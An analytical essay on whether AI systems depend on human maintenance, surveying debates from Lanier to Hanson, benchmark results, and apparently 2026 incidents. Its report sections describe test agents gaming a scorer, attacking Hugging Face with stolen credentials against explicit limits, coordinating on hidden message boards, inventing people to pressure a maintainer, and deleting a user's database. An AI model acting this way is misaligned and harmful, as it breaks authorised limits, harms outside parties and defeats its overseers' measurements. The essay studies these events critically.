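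He expected that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre for another twenty or thirty years, maintaining computers would occupy almost everyone. He called this "a planet of helpdesks" and half seriously welcomed it as full employment. He thought bad software would also keep ambitious biotechnology, including biological weapons, difficult and expensive, which made the most annoying features of computers humanity's "best insurance" for long-term survival. He did not expect tiny robots to take over, because they would either run old software, evolve as slowly as natural organisms, or do new things while depending on people, and in each case people would remain in control.

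He did worry about technology in general. He feared the very rich would buy near-immortality and become almost a separate species, and he thought treating machines as autonomous was a way for people to avoid responsibility.

As Lanier expected, the predicted takeover did not happen around 2020. But most people do not work on helpdesks either, even though the world runs far more software than in 2000, so each program must need much less labour than it did then. In his joke, the crash saves humanity only because it comes before the robots finish, and brittle software does not guarantee that timing.

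### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the people Lanier had in mind, answered in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that complex software need not be brittle. He cited programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in intensive care and hardly ever break down. He knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused, and said that nobody could claim the same for human pilots.

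Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underrate long-term progress. His example was the biochemists who, in 1985, had spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the job in 15 years. He thought software was improving too, but more slowly than hardware. Three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years.

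He also denied that a machine with human abilities would need an enormous hand-written program. By his estimate, the useful part of the human genome is only about 23 million bytes, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections, because the connections organise themselves as the brain develops and interacts with the world. Neural networks and other self-organising methods could likewise become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules.

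Language models support this part of the reply, since they can usually answer a misspelt question that would make an older program stop with an error message. But the aircraft and hospital examples do not refute the maintenance argument, because teams of people test and update such software. The examples show that people can prevent brittleness with enough care, but the argument is about what happens without that care. Similarly, rising productivity reduces the number of people needed to maintain each program, but some are still needed.

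When Lanier returned to brittleness in a later essay, the programmer Eric Raymond objected in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that living things are brittle too, since a single mutation in certain fruit fly genes can drastically alter the fly's body. Yet organisms last without outside maintenance because they repair themselves and reproduce.

### Hanson and Lemire on software rot

The maintenance argument would fail if AI systems could repair themselves. But the economist Robin Hanson hypothesizes that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next, a pattern he sees in software, brains, companies and species. If so, a self-repairing AI might still not last forever, because its own repairs could cause it to age.

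In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire challenged this argument. He accepted that old software fails when nobody updates it, but denied that the updates damage it. He cited the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which began as a tool for one kind of personal computer and now runs much of the internet. It had over 20 million lines of code, far more than anyone could remember, written by more than 14,000 programmers. Lemire argued that it had become more flexible as it grew.

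Lemire attributed this partly to modularity. If a phone makes no sound, an engineer can look in the sound driver, which may have a few thousand lines of code, and ignore the millions of others. He also argued that if Hanson were right, heavily developed software should age faster than software that people seldom change, but he thought the opposite was true. He saw no reason why an AI could not be immortal for all practical purposes.

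In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains the problem by distinguishing architecture from content. Content is whatever people can change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. As people add content to an architecture, the architecture becomes harder to change. Linux could grow for decades because its basic design continued to suit a stable problem. When a problem needs a different design, people usually have to start again. This happens too often to be explained by Lemire's view that young programmers just prefer writing new code to reading old code.

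In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson admits that generalist species are an important exception, since they seem to have stayed adaptable over immense periods even though individual animals age and die. He suspects that preserving this ability has required large sacrifices. He doubts visions of a single superintelligent mind that rules forever and keeps improving itself, because he thinks their proponents underestimate rot.

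Lemire's evidence is strong against the claim that updates always ruin software, but thousands of people maintain Linux, so its history does not establish that software can last without human maintenance. The rot Hanson describes is too slow to offer much protection. He guessed that a computer emulation of a human brain might work for a few centuries of its own experience before it became too fragile, at which point a copy made from a new scan of a young person could replace it. AI systems that could train successors might also replace themselves before they became too rigid.

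### Cantrill on engineering

Bryan Cantrill co-founded Oxide, a company that designs its own server computers. On a June 2023 podcast, *Okay, Doomer* (Cantrill and Leventhal, 2023), he and his colleague Adam Leventhal argued that the machines in stories of AI doom would be incredibly hard to get right. That October he made the case at length in a conference talk, *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023).

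Cantrill reasoned that an AI would have to make weapons to kill everyone, and that making things takes more than intelligence. As evidence, he described faults that had nearly put his company out of business. In one, a new processor restarted every 1.25 seconds and never began working, though the power supply did extremely well on every test. After weeks of desperate experiments, including joining pins that were not supposed to matter, the engineers found that the voltage regulator set the right voltage but never sent the processor a message confirming it. In another, a network card worked only some of the time until they reset it twice. Older start-up software had hidden the problem for years by doing the same.

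In such cases, the documentation was wrong and the solution should not have worked. Cantrill credited his team's resilience, teamwork and curiosity for solving the problems. He concluded that AI could be useful to engineers but "cannot engineer autonomously", and added that it has no arms or legs. He dismissed the risk that AI would cause human extinction but took its other dangers seriously, including racism and economic dislocation.

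These stories are more about building machines than maintaining them, but they still support premise 4, since a system that cannot trace such faults could not keep its own computers running. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, a podcast episode about the talk, Liron (2025) completely disagrees that physical engineering is too complex for an AI to outdo human teams. Cantrill shows that reading the manual is not enough, but he does not show that only people can do the rest. One of his hardest faults, which was corrupting data throughout the machine, was solved when a less expert colleague noticed that several memory addresses looked oddly alike. One can test whether an AI agent notices such things and keeps investigating for weeks, and the test does not require deciding whether the agent has a character.

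Two years later, in *Trust as Infrastructure* (Cantrill, 2025), Cantrill said he absolutely stood by the earlier talk, and called databases, operating systems and similar software work that is "never done". He also told the story of an AI coding agent that wiped its user's database after the user had told it to make no changes without permission. He argued that a computer cannot be accountable, so people held the company's chief executive responsible. But the story also shows that a system's long-term upkeep may matter little, since the agent only had to work long enough to delete the data.

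Others have continued to use the argument. Mueller's 2025 paper relies on AI's need for people to supply electricity and equipment. In *Notes from Bryan Cantrill's "Intelligence is not Enough"*, Nielsen approvingly repeats Cantrill's claim that a superintelligence would never have suggested his team's solutions.

Lanier, Cantrill and Mueller all conclude that AI will not take over or destroy humanity, but Lehman, Parnas and Sculley do not draw that conclusion in the works described here. They wrote about the cost and quality of software that people want to keep using, so citing them establishes the premise that software needs human maintenance, but not the conclusion about AI. Hanson goes a little further by using software rot to question whether a superintelligence could last forever, but his argument is compatible with AI being dangerous for centuries. In the podcast interview *Software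 Rot & the Economics of Code* (Filiatrault and Hanson, 2025), he still holds that large programs inevitably rot, and he discusses how AI could make programmers richer by increasing demand for their work.

### Lasting a year and lasting three days

A calculation with assumed numbers helps to show which dangers the argument covers. Suppose that an unattended AI system has a 10 percent chance each week of developing a fault that will stop it for good unless something repairs it. Let *q* be this weekly chance, *r* the share of such faults that the system repairs, and *t* the number of weeks. If the risk is the same every week, then

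chance of still running after *t* weeks = (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ᵗ

If a system has a 10 percent chance each week of a fault that stops it, and nothing is repaired, it has about a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a year (0.9^52) and about a 96 percent chance of completing a three-day action (0.9^(3/7)). If the system repairs 90 percent of its faults, the weekly risk falls to 1 percent and its chance of lasting a year rises to about 59 percent.

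| Share of faults repaired (assumed) | Three days | Four weeks | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 66% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 99.6% | 96% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 95% | 59% |

Nobody has measured the true rates, which would differ greatly between a single program and a data centre. Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification. A system fits the world best when it is new, so its first few days may be safer than the table shows. Its later years may be worse, because Parnas's "ignorant surgery" would make successful repairs rarer. Both corrections increase the difference between short and long periods.

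The maintenance argument is a serious objection to stories in which machines run the world for generations after people have gone. It hardly applies to a danger that lasts only a few days. The July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its own agents, took about three days. Damage done in that time can be permanent even if the system then crashes and never restarts.

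Poor maintenance can even cause harm. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code left in the program behaved unexpectedly. Lanier expected bad software to stop dangerous machines, but in this case the bad software kept running and caused the loss.

The table shows that lasting for longer periods depends heavily on repairs. A system that repaired 90 percent of failures would be about 140 times as likely to last a year as one that repaired none, and a system that repaired 99 percent would be more likely than not to last a decade. Coding agents already repair some software, although replacing failed chips and disks is a different kind of work. Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends on what machines can do at the time. It was plainly true when Lanier wrote in 2000, but anyone who relies on it now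 has to check it again.

### Harmful programs that keep running

The maintenance argument applies only to AI systems operating without people, but people may maintain a harmful system because it is useful to them. Suppose an insurer's program wrongly rejects one valid claim in twenty. If the program saves the company more than the complaints cost, the company will keep paying engineers to maintain it. Criminals likewise repair and update malicious software that earns them money.

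Lanier complained in his own essay that Americans borrowed money they did not need because simplistic credit-rating programs rewarded them for it. He thought these programs worked badly, yet people rearranged their finances to suit them and lenders still trusted them. Parnas wrote that many old programs had become "essential cogs" in the machinery of society. Such programs are hard to switch off even when everyone agrees that they are bad. Lanier's planet of helpdesks would have the same problem, because billions of people who spend their working lives maintaining software could keep dangerous software running too.

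People can stop a system that depends on them, provided that those who maintain it want to. They may not know that the system is causing harm, or they may profit from the harm. If one company refuses to maintain the system, another may take over the work.

Some malicious programs have also kept spreading after their makers apparently abandoned them. Conficker, a worm that copies itself between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. At first it exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already corrected, so it could infect only computers without the update. Later versions also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. Security companies and internet authorities worked together to block the web addresses where the worm could receive instructions. Its makers released their last known version in April 2009, but earlier versions went on infecting computers for years.

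A worm can replace the copies it loses, so the calculation for a single system does not apply to it. If a tenth of the copies disappear every week, the total stays steady as long as every nine survivors produce one new copy. The population may last for years even if each copy is short-lived, although a fault that affected every copy at once could still end it.

Conficker depended on other people, who paid for the electricity, replaced broken parts and kept the infected computers connected, mostly without knowing that the worm was there. It needed no maintainers of its own as long as enough old, unprotected Windows computers remained in use. Infections dwindled as people updated or replaced those machines, as one would expect from Lehman's law, but this took more than a decade.

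## Do systems with fixed weights adapt and act on their own?

The Conficker worm kept infecting computers for years, but every copy did only what its makers had programmed it to do. Some people expect a language model with fixed weights to be similarly limited. They reason that training settles everything the model can do, so it will fail in situations nobody prepared it for and will never go beyond its instructions. Either prediction could be right while the other is wrong. Game results from 2026 test the first, and two security evaluations that went wrong that July test the second.

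### Games without instructions

Chollet's test ARC-AGI-3 is made of games without instructions. A player has to try moves to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC tests, explains that each game is a sequence of levels, so a player can apply what it learned on earlier levels to later ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the aim is to find out whether a system can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without earlier exposure or special preparation.

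ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. If the baseline is 40 actions and an AI system finishes in 20, the system needed half as much experience of the level as a typical successful player.

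The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. Action efficiency reasonably measures how much a player gets out of each move, but it leaves out the computing done between moves, so a system could work for an hour before every action and still count as efficient.

### The rise in scores during 2026

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by an AI system was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, published the same month, concluded from results on a preview version that even systems good at static puzzles lacked "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". ARC Prize reported scores of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

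These three scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a plain program that gives every company's model the same information about the game and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. ARC Prize also ran Astra in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that this harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score there was 99.9 percent. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent therefore comes from running the same model in two different ways and does not show progress over time.

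ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it does before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the better memory, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra at the "none" setting in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects TNW's previous comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

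ARC Prize does not state whether Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played. But the only things it mentions Astra carrying from one move to the next are notes, preserved reasoning and compacted conversation, all forms of in-context learning. The same model produced every score in the table, from 17.5 to 99.9 percent, and the biggest differences came from how much of the current game it could retain. That would be surprising if Astra were only reproducing solutions from its training.

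Memory does not fully explain Astra's score, though. In July OpenAI had tried the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Sol's overall score tripled but was still far below Astra's, so Astra's training must also have made it better at using what it retained.

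Astra's behaviour in a third arrangement, which let it write and run programs, gives some idea of what this was. In a maze-like game, it started with a program for finding its way around. When it met guards, it wrote rules for combat, and later it added a model of moving patrols. It also built a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, which gave it a way to notice that its plan was failing, unlike the sphex wasp. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with its human results, because the people had no programming tools or even a scratch pad.

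In the Provider Adapter harness, where a comparison with people is fairer, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. But the computation for that run cost $17,332, while human participants received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and their brains used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game.

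ARC Prize warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it has accordingly refused to call Astra AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, which makes a rule easier to confirm than it would be in a hospital or a market. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but Astra still failed more than a third of the test with that harness.

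Preparation aimed at the test may still explain part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier ARC tests became vulnerable to overfitting once training data began to target them. Even so, Astra had to discover each game's particular rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), which draws on recordings of people thinking aloud as they played, describes language-model agents as rapidly closing the gap with humans on interactive tests.

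The March survey treated failure on these games as evidence that AI systems lacked autonomous learning. Anyone who accepted that inference should also accept the later success as evidence of some autonomous learning. Someone could consistently reject both inferences, for example because the games are too simple to show much either way, but then the low scores in March were not evidence for the learning view.

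### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. If a model finishes half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, its horizon is four hours, even if the model itself needs only ten minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the figure gives little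 indication of how far above 16 hours the true value is.

Long tasks usually contain surprises, such as a program that will not install or an early mistake that shows up later, and a model that could not react to them would seldom finish. But METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks, not their novelty, and a long task can consist of many familiar steps. The time horizons are therefore better evidence that models can do a lot of work without help than that they can handle the unexpected.

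### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program using one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The best independent account of what happened is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI.

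Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some found traces of other agents in a service they shared. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the work they shared was about deceiving the program that scored them.

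Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, and the agents expected to find clues about the scoring there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and copied four private collections of code. The report calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

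Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found agents acknowledging in their written reasoning that their actions were not part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join. Another refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part.

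At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking and was only completing a task. The transcripts contradict the claim that it did not know, at least if "know" means that an agent's written reasoning identified the activity as out of bounds. They are more consistent with a Hugging Face employee's remark, quoted by Fortune, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

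Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading because the transcripts were far too long for people. The AI readers made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The counts of motives and attitudes are therefore less certain than the outline of events, which fits OpenAI's report.

The agents also changed how they worked during those days. On 10 July, one agent found the message board too crowded and created a folder where others could leave it replies. Some hours later, another agent looked inside such a folder, copied the idea, and eventually collected 124 entries in its own. When an agent near the end of its computing budget came across another with the same task and a much larger budget, it passed on its findings, and the second agent skipped an inspection that the first had already done.

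The agents also corrected some of their errors. When their computers began restarting without explanation, the group at first blamed a shortage of memory, but that theory lost support after other agents reported restarts when there was plenty of memory. They never corrected their most serious mistake, a false belief that 1,200 agents shared and that led to the whole attack. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they did not submit them because they had read a paper on the test and expected the scorer to check how they got each answer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have had full marks on the second day.

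Neither report includes information on whether the models' weights were fixed during the July runs. OpenAI calls the runs evaluations, which ordinarily test a model without training it. When OpenAI says the weights were later "locked down", it means that it restricted access to the files. Wijk and colleagues report that a restart returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board intact. Everything the agents are known to have learned during the attack could have passed through text, without any change to their weights.

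### The British test runs

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar, smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

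Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long sequence, so they are not all independent. In that sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

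The agents did not have to escape to do this. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it thought models with safety training would not need that instruction. OpenAI's agents broke an explicit rule, whereas AISI's agents did something their instructions did not mention. Limiting the agents to a fixed set of approved behaviours would have prevented both actions.

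AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and that later agents found and used them. AISI does not report whether the weights were fixed either.

### What counts as learning

These incidents are difficult for supporters of the learning view, who have to decide whether reading a message board counts as learning.

An agent that copies another's folder, or skips an inspection because a predecessor has done it, behaves differently because of what it has encountered while working. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this storage-based adaptation. If this counts as learning, present agents already learn, whether or not their weights ever change. They would then have some experience-based autonomy, and nobody could call them safe on the ground that they have none.

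If instead only weight updates count as learning, then on the available evidence the agents that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing in those days and were not autonomous. Autonomy can be defined this way, but the definition puts those agents in the same class as a chatbot that writes birthday poems, and the people who protect Hugging Face's servers need to tell the two apart.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models facing a difficult or impossible task attack something outside their authorised target. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a rate of 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0 percent for Astra. OpenAI ran the test itself and modelled it on one incident, so the result is weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere. But the announcement does not attribute this large difference to any learning in use. A criterion based only on whether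 weights update after release would not capture it.

Supporters of the view could choose a standard between the two, such as Byrnes's open-ended accumulation of ideas. The agents on the message board met part of this standard, since they developed shared tools and gave up a refuted theory. But there was also much confusion on the board, and activity fell sharply after many agents stopped running on 12 July. One could fairly conclude that the agents lacked open-ended learning, but that would mean 700 agents carried out an attack without it, so its absence does not protect against attacks of this kind.

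Weight changes did matter earlier, during training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases in which an agent was rewarded for cheating and so became more likely to cheat again. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original and copied it. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding computer system more often over the part of training that OpenAI examined. They learned to improvise ways of communicating too, which OpenAI thinks made the July message board more likely.

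So learning helped cause the attack, but much of that learning happened before the test began. Someone who asks only whether a system is still learning will miss this earlier learning.

Training and use were not clearly separated either. The first improvised message board appeared in May, during training runs, when an agent could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking whether others had it. By the end of that month, agents had accessed the internet without permission. Models in training are learning by any definition, and these models could already affect systems they were not supposed to touch. Definitions that apply only after release exclude this period.

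### Faulty tests

A defender of fixed-weight systems can reply that these were bad tests. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards that its customers' agents run with. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding program, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been.

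These incidents are a poor basis for estimating a general rate of misbehaviour. If "tens of thousands" means that OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them used the board. AISI's agents kept to the test in 112 of 122 runs. Both organisations had set out to measure the most that a model could do, in set-ups unlike ordinary use.

It is a weaker defence of the claim that such systems cannot go beyond their instructions, because one clear case refutes that claim. The faults also don't explain all of the behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had no legitimate way to succeed, but AISI reports similar behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. The task that prompted the first message to other agents in May was an ordinary request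 that depended on a missing file.

### Goals that people supplied

Samuel would probably have pointed out that people gave the agents their goal. OpenAI asked them to pass a test, and they derived everything else from that, including the attack. OpenAI's technical report supports this reading, calling the agents' actions a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation. AISI likewise concludes that its agents acted as they did to complete the task it had set them.

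This reply is mostly right about goal autonomy. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and none of the accounts describes an agent that set out to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI wanted to find out whether a model could exploit a particular weakness, and a faked pass would have defeated that purpose. Like the program in Mueller's boat race, the agents pursued the score rather than the goal it was meant to measure.

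Some behaviour is harder to derive from the assigned task. Several agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget noted that ending its run would help the group but might forfeit its own result, then agreed to end it. Failing a task is not a means to passing it, so Samuel's subsidiary intentions do not cover the case well.

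The agents may have volunteered for simpler reasons than a new goal of their own. Many of them had already concluded that they could not pass. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and Wijk and colleagues mention that messages on the board may have looked to them like instructions. The agents seem to have applied a trained habit of cooperation in a setting where nobody had planned for it. A developer can therefore supply every goal and habit and still be unable to predict from them what a thousand agents will do together, though the agents' behaviour does not amount to self-legislation in Kant's sense.

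### Adaptation that ends with the session

The reply that best fits ARC-AGI-3 is that none of this adaptation lasts. Astra keeps its notes for only one game, so it can master a maze and begin the next game with no record of having seen one. A person who has played fifty games brings that experience to the next. Even a score of 99.9 percent therefore does not answer Patel's complaint that models do not improve on the job.

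The reply is only partly true of the agents in the July incidents. An agent's session ended when its run did, but what it had written stayed available to others, so knowledge could last without any single agent remembering it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model from the one behind most of the attack found technical material that earlier agents had left, and used it to regain control of an internal OpenAI service. AISI's agents also reused their predecessors' accounts.

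People can delete notes, however, which is an advantage of adaptation through text. On 6 July OpenAI erased one message board when it replaced the service that agents were misusing. But two days later, agents that could not have read the old messages built a new board. According to OpenAI, they had picked up the habit in training, so erasing the messages did not remove it. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 stores that agents had been using for messages.

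## Can AI systems maintain their own software and hardware?

OpenAI could disable the agents' message stores because its own staff ran the computers that hosted them. According to the maintenance argument, AI systems will continue to depend on people in this way because they cannot make the repairs they need to keep running. Researchers have tested how well agents maintain software, but work on hardware and electricity consists mostly of forecasts.

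### Why maintenance is more than a series of repairs

An agent can complete a task and still leave the program harder to change than it needs to be. Suppose a government raises a tax from 20 to 21 percent, and a company's payroll program contains the old rate in forty places. One agent replaces all forty numbers. Another stores the rate in a single place and has the rest of the program look it up. Both versions pay people correctly, so a test that ends after one repair gives both agents full marks, but the second version will be much easier to change when the tax rises again.

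*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on code they wrote earlier. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent has an empty folder and a description of what the program should do. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new description and the folder as it left it, but no record of the earlier session. It never sees the tests used to check whether its program works.

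In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching code. At first the tool only has to search Python files. Later it has to handle JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, make automatic corrections, and finally support three more languages. An agent that scatters rules for Python throughout its first version has to rewrite much of the program at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

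None of the 15 models tested solved any problem correctly from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. This is a harsh measure because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 succeeded 28.1 percent of the time on the tests for the new checkpoint alone, and 66.8 percent of the time on the core tests, which cover only what the description states or shows explicitly. Its programs therefore usually did their main job but often failed in cases the agent had to anticipate. Across all the models, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6 percent to 35.5 percent as the problems went on.

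Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. A program consists of functions, named pieces that each do one job. A function's complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every decision it contains. They give each function a "mass" and then calculate how much of the program's total mass sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

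erosion = mass of the complex functions / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, and four functions of complexity 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × 5 = 25. Erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. If a programmer splits the large function into four small ones like the others, erosion falls to 0, although the program still does the same thing. If the programmer adds the next feature to the large function instead, erosion rises.

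The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs and in 53 percent of the projects' histories. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly by writing nearly identical instructions for seven options instead of writing them once. This resembles what Parnas called "ignorant surgery".

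Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the projects'. That comparison is less reliable, because a step in a project's history may be a one-line correction, whereas every checkpoint involves adding a new feature. People also did not attempt the same 36 problems under the same conditions, so it is hard to know how much of the decline comes from the agents and how much from adding features without seeing any tests.

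Better instructions made the agents' code tidier at the start, but most agents did not keep it tidy. When the researchers listed bad habits for the agents to avoid, erosion fell by between a third and nearly 60 percent in three OpenAI models. Only GPT-5.4's code then improved as the problems went on. The same instructions lowered the share of checkpoints that passed every test by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

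### Maintaining code that people wrote

Maintaining software usually means changing code that other people wrote. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this with 100 tasks built from 68 real projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the agents must change it until it passes the tests of a later version. People took an average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes to get from one version to the other. An "architect" agent examines the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, then a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. This cycle repeats up to 20 times. The published collection has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

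After each round, *i*, the program gets a score, *a*ᵢ. A score of 1 means that it passes as many tests as the later version, 0 means no progress, and −1 means that the agents have broken everything that used to work. The scores from all *N* rounds go into a weighted average:

EvoScore = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ), where *n* = *N*

If γ is 1, every round counts equally, and if it is larger, later rounds count for more. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in three rounds, while another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 1, both average 0.5. With γ = 2, the declining pair gets 0.46 and the improving pair 0.63. A larger γ therefore gives higher scores to agents whose early work makes later work easier.

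The agents' most common weakness was breaking code that had worked. Most of the 20 models caused at least one previously passing test to fail in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half. The count includes tests that an agent broke and then repaired in the next round, so it measures care more than final success. However, an unattended system that breaks something it depends on may not get a chance to repair it.

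Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with the code people had written. Fifteen of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as line length and naming, better than people did, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account.

Orlanski and colleagues also cite *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a test that chains an agent's work across 98 milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80 percent to 38 percent. All three tests suggest that agents are worse at a long series of changes than one would expect from their results on single repairs. But these results will soon be out of date. In SWE-CI, every company's newer models beat its older ones, and those released in 2026 improved most. The newest models tested in SlopCodeBench were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which already have successors.

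### The port of Bun

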